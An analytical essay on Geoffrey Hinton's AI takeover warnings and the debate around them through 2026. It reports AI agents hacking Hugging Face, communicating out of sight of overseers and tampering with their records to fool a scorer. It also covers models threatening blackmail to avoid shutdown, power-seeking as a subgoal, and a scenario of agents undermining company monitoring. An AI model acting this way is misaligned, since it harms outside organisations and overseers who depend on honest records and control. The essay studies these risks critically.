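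The BabyLM Challenge, which researchers started in 2023, tests how much of this training data is necessary. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in the stricter track. Warstadt and colleagues analysed more than 30 entries and found that the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The challenge focuses on grammar and language comprehension, so the result does not mean that a small model can acquire a chatbot's general knowledge. But it suggests that developers use so much text partly because they have it, and that networks trained by backpropagation can learn the structure of a language from far less.

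Hinton replied to the objection at the CBMM panel. He said that people had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network learn from the same small amount of data, even though the undergraduate already knows a great deal. If the undergraduate is instead compared with a trained language model, Hinton said, "there's not nearly so much difference" in how quickly the two pick up a new task. PaLM needed only two worked examples in its prompt to explain a new joke.

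This answers the complaint that language models are slow to pick up new tasks well, but it does not support the claim about backpropagation. When a chatbot learns from examples in its prompt, its weights do not change. Backpropagation produced the ability to learn this way, and that took an enormous amount of text. Evolution also gave the undergraduate a head start, but a limited one. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, far too few to set the brain's 100 trillion connections individually, so much of what the undergraduate knows must come from experience. That experience includes years of seeing and handling things, which a word count leaves out.

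By 2026 Hinton thought models could get "hugely smarter without a lot more data." Fortune (2026) reports his argument that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and use the inconsistency as a training signal. A contradiction shows that some belief is wrong, but not which one. That matters less where a model can check its conclusions, as in mathematics, than it does for questions about history or people.

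### Whether the brain has a better rule

Some neuroscientists think the brain's learning rule is better than backpropagation at the kind of learning animals have to do. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that led the bear to expect the sound. Some of these connections also lead it to expect the smell, so it would expect the smell less strongly, even though it had predicted the smell correctly.

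Song and colleagues propose that the brain changes its activity before its connections. In their method, prospective configuration, the network holds the input and the correct output fixed while the activity between them settles into a pattern that fits both. It then changes the connection weights to make that pattern more likely next time. While settling, the bear's network can detect that its prediction of the smell is about to get worse and compensate for it.

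In simulations, this method beat backpropagation when networks had to update after every example, had few examples or faced changing conditions. Networks using it also forgot less when they alternated between two tasks, each requiring them to recognise five types of clothing. Animals face these conditions all the time, whereas backpropagation works best when it can average over many examples, as it can when copies are pooled. Song and colleagues also used the method to reproduce results from learning experiments on people and rats that backpropagation could not account for.

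Song and colleagues tested networks that were tiny compared with a language model, using standard collections of small pictures and simple control tasks. Letting the activity settle also takes a lot of computation, though they cite a faster variant and think analog hardware could speed it up further. Their work undermines the general claim that the brain's algorithm is worse, but it does not refute Hinton's claim about large digital systems, because nobody has shown that the method scales to trillions of words.

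It is also not certain that the brain avoids backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a model of how cortical circuits could do something similar, and measurements that could distinguish it from rival models. If the model is right, brains and chatbots learn by similar rules, and the digital advantage consists of copying, speed and the amount of data.

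### Learning after release

According to Brown, Hinton said at EmTech that whenever one copy "learns anything, all the others know it." That describes training, but the copies of a chatbot that serve the public normally run with fixed weights, so what one learns in a conversation does not reach the others unless the company uses the conversation in later training. Copies can still send each other messages, as OpenAI's agents did in an incident in July 2026, but then they are exchanging text, much as people do.

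Researchers are working to change this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, counts 87 papers on updating weights during use and describes the field as growing fast. Some systems train briefly on each question before answering it. Others turn their reasoning into lasting memories, or have a periodic "sleep" phase in which they transfer recent experience into their weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) instead studies agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen.

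One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. Another is that an updated model has to be checked again. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, because its benchmark results, safety tests and outside approvals apply to one particular set of weights. A company that let its chatbot learn from every conversation would be running a model that nobody had tested. Companies could accept that risk, and deployed copies would then share what they learned much as Hinton described.

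## The takeover warning and what Hinton wanted done

Hinton told Sreenivasan that people might not find a way to control a superintelligence, and that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence." In a few hundred years, he said, there might be only digital intelligences and no people. He called this possible and gave no probability. He compared predicting the future to looking into fog, where you can see clearly at 100 yards but see nothing at 200, and he put the limit of prediction at about five years.

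Fog absorbs or scatters the same share of light over every yard. If a tenth of the light gets through 100 yards, only a hundredth gets through 200. Forecasts of a fast-growing technology become less reliable in a similar way as they extend further ahead, because small disagreements about growth compound. If two quantities start equal and one doubles every year while the other triples, they differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five.

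Hinton's five years end in May 2028. By autumn 2026 he was giving shorter deadlines, though for preparing rather than for a takeover. He told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he said people had "a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

### Why a machine would seek control

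At EmTech, six days before the broadcast, Hinton explained why a machine would take control, which he did not do in his interview with Sreenivasan. He said AI systems lack people's built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, but he worried that someone would give them the ability to set their own subgoals. According to Brown, Hinton thought they would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal."

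An AI system told to cut a company's energy bill could do so more easily if it had access to the thermostats, could overrule staff who turn them up, and could prevent anyone from switching it off before it finished. A system that judges plans only by how well they achieve the goal will take such steps whenever they help more than they hinder. Most attempts to gain power would fail and waste effort if the system were weak, but many would be easy for one much more intelligent than the people around it. The warning therefore depends partly on whether digital networks, which can pool what they learn, will surpass people.

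Hinton argued that keeping such a system away from machinery would not be enough, because it could manipulate people into acting for it. It would have learned how from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He said a skilled manipulator could get people to invade a building in Washington without setting foot there, apparently alluding to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

In September 2026 Hinton gave the *Atlantic* a more detailed example, which Ma recounts. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one works out that the request was meant to give people a better world, and so probably didn't mean killing them.

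The second half of the example weakens the first, since it suggests that more intelligence would prevent the disaster. Hinton answered that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, and that present systems mainly try "to achieve whatever goal you give them." He added that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control because that is how to get things done. In August 2025 he had proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, but nobody knows how to build that.

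Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the idea that intelligent machines would want to dominate people. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that humans have both intelligence and a drive to dominate because they evolved as social animals that compete for status, and that an intelligent machine with no such history would lack the drive unless someone built it in.

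This is a good reply to films in which a computer wakes up and decides to rule the world, but Hinton also assumes that machines start without drives of their own. In his argument, they seek control as a means to some other goal. LeCun's better reply is that engineers choose a system's objectives and can add limits that it must respect. They disagree about whether engineers can make those limits hold in a system looking for ways to reach its goal.

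### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

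The break-in supports Hinton's account of subgoals. Nobody had told the agents to contact each other or attack another company, but they did both to get a passing score, without needing any drive to dominate. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, which fits Hinton's point that understanding what people want does not guarantee doing it. OpenAI was not the only company affected. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had also hacked outside organisations.

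It was still far from a takeover. The agents were working toward a test score, not lasting power over people. OpenAI had assigned them to hack, and many of them were mistakenly given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to Ma, Hinton said the agents had conspired to deceive human researchers. Wijk and colleagues describe a narrower deception, in which the agents tampered with records of their own work to deceive the automated scorer, though people read the same records.

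Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, takes a darker view of the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She fears that a later group of agents could hide inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and draw in newer models, until the company and eventually governments depended on systems the group controlled. She concedes that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or "play the long game".

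Her percentage is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure progress towards a takeover. The early steps she describes resemble things the agents did, but there is no comparable evidence for the last step, from control of a company to power over governments. That step also depends on how much authority people hand over.

Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton also cites models that threatened blackmail to avoid being switched off. The best-known cases come from fictional scenarios that Anthropic designed to test for this. They show that models can adopt avoiding shutdown as a subgoal when the situation encourages it, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

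### Radiologists and Hinton's record

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record in September 2026. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein, according to Constantin. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang gave radiology as his example.

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) overstates this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. But the advice was bad because, as the same article points out, radiologists do much more than interpret images. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang argues that AI has increased demand for radiologists by helping hospitals handle more cases.

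Hinton partly conceded to Sreenivasan that his prediction had missed. The rapid reading of medical scans was "slightly slower than I expected, but it's coming," he said, according to the PBS transcript. "Slightly" understated the delay, since the first of his deadlines had passed two years earlier.

The mistake is relevant to the takeover warning because Hinton moved too quickly from what a network could do to what would happen in the world. A takeover also depends on things outside his field, such as how institutions respond and how much access they give machines. The Observation Deck goes further and says his warnings far exceed his expertise. That criticism is fair for his forecasts about jobs but less fair for his discussion of how trained networks pursue goals, which is close to his own subject.

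Huang is wrong to say "all", because for decades Hinton correctly expected neural networks to succeed when most AI researchers did not. Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would progress. His prediction about radiologists was too early, but TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quotes him as saying that ten years earlier he "didn't believe we'd get here". Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on.

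### Ten to twenty per cent

After the 2023 interview, Hinton began to put a number on the risk from AI. Constantin describes it as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. These outcomes differ, and neither is quite the loss of control that Hinton meant by "existential threat" in 2023.

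Huang said the figure was "not grounded on science", and Hinton more or less agrees. Scribner notes that Hinton told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess". In September, Hinton told Australian radio that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%.

Hinton replied to Huang that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Avoiding a 10% risk is sensible, but the comparison does not show that the risk from AI is 10%. It also leaves out what makes the decision hard. A passenger can easily wait for the next bus, whereas giving up AI would mean giving up the medical advances that Hinton himself expects. And if one country gave up AI, another could still develop it and put everyone at risk. He made a better point in the same interview: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." People usually learn to manage a technology from its accidents, and they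 could not do that after a permanent loss of control.

### From rejecting a pause to backing a slowdown

Hinton called the six-month pause "completely unrealistic", though he granted that the letter might have been a sensible way to get media attention. At EmTech he said that stopping might even be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. As Hinton had expected, no leading developer paused for six months. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company that year.

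In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A ban with no end date is a bigger request than a six-month pause, so he was evidently no longer judging proposals only by whether they were likely to succeed. But the ban covered fewer systems than the pause, which applied to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and it left room for useful systems that fall short of superintelligence.

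On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Wood outlines his three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside companies, which Amodei promised for Anthropic
- shared safety benchmarks and limits on the pace of progress among leading companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments

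Hinton called the warning sensible and said it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knew how to control them. Two months later, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him "definitely" in the "slow it down, fast" camp.

Kennedy's label needs some qualification. In an October podcast, Hinton said that AI would not stop and that its risks were no reason to refuse to use it, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Ma reports that Hinton wants regulation to work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. As in 2023, he thinks AI development will continue, but he now thinks it is worth asking for a slower pace.

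In 2023 Hinton thought competition made a pause hopeless, but Ma reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's call to slow down. Dina describes a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies argued that competitive pressure keeps each company from slowing down on its own. A common limit could solve that problem, though Amodei concedes that companies would need exemptions from antitrust law to agree on one. Huang rejects the employees' reasoning. He says that nobody is forcing the companies to release untested products, and that if they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down."

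### From company experiments to outside evaluators

Hinton trusted company researchers' experiments more than philosophers' speculation, because anyone who has written a program knows how quickly testing it can show that they misunderstood it. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Cotra, who had worked on AI risk for years, lists five things about the incident that she had got badly wrong before she saw the records.

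His 2023 answer did not say who should check the company. In September 2026 he and more than 100 other experts signed a letter calling for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* that the evaluators would review models, safeguards, incidents of real-world harm, and how companies train and oversee their systems. Another signatory, David Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic, said companies should not be "grading their own homework". Hinton told the *Atlantic* that voluntary restraint was better than nothing but not enough, and that the government needed its own independent evaluators.

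Wijk and colleagues' investigation shows what outsiders can do and where they depend on the company. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI supplied the records, providing a fuller set only after the investigators pointed out gaps, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that while drafting they considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. An evaluator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about that.

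Hinton also favours something like drug approval, which would require companies to show that a product is safe before selling it. According to Ma, lawmakers liked this comparison at a Senate briefing Hinton attended on 16 September. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. In the United States, however, a company also needs permission to begin testing an experimental drug on people. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to run dangerous experiments.

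### Half the money for safety

Hinton told Sreenivasan that about 99% of the money went into developing AI and 1% into "people saying, oh, these things might be dangerous", and that the split should be more like 50-50. He gave no source for the 99%, and it was probably a figure of speech.

Two months later OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. One of the team's leaders was Ilya Sutskever, who had founded a company with Hinton that Google later bought. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share. In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, which was less than he had asked for in 2023. None of the companies CBS asked would say how much they devoted to it.

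In a rough estimate for 2026, Huang told Klein that most AI companies put 80% of their effort into making models more capable, and 董 reports the other 20% as safety evaluation. Huang was talking about testing products, whereas Hinton meant work on the dangers of AI, including how to keep control of a superintelligence, so the estimate does not show that safety's share has risen twentyfold since 2023. Safety work is also hard to separate from work on capability, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

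Huang expects the proportions to reverse, as at Nvidia, where he says verification takes about 80% of the effort. He therefore wants a larger share for testing than Hinton wanted for safety, though he calls Hinton's warnings irresponsible. Hinton told Kennedy that people were still "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence.

### Whether countries will cooperate

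Hinton was most hopeful about cooperation between countries. He compared their shared interest in preventing a takeover to that of the two sides in the Cold War, who cooperated to prevent nuclear war.

A shared danger does not always stop governments from racing ahead. On a simple calculation, a government will race if it expects to gain more than its loss in a takeover multiplied by the amount it thinks racing raises the chance of one. Hinton's argument establishes that the loss would be enormous for everybody. But a government that believes racing hardly raises the chance of a takeover may still race, and experts who place the risk anywhere between 1% and 99% cannot easily persuade it otherwise. It may also race because it expects its rival to do so.

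Nuclear weapons were easier in both respects. Both sides had seen what a bomb does to a city, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover. They could also count each other's missile silos by satellite, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like any other from the outside.

The United States and China have made a start with a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, which came out of a summit in September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders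 had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

The two governments describe loss of control as a common problem, as Hinton expected, but have not announced limits that either could check. On 13 October, between the two summits, he and about 400 other scientists asked for more in a letter. Constantin reports that it proposed a global organisation to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. BNN Bloomberg reports that, in the short term, they wanted developers to keep such models strictly isolated and disconnected from the internet.

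Hinton's expectations have become gloomier. In November 2026, according to TechRadar, he warned that governments might not regulate AI properly until after a serious incident. The Cold War offers some support for that view, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.
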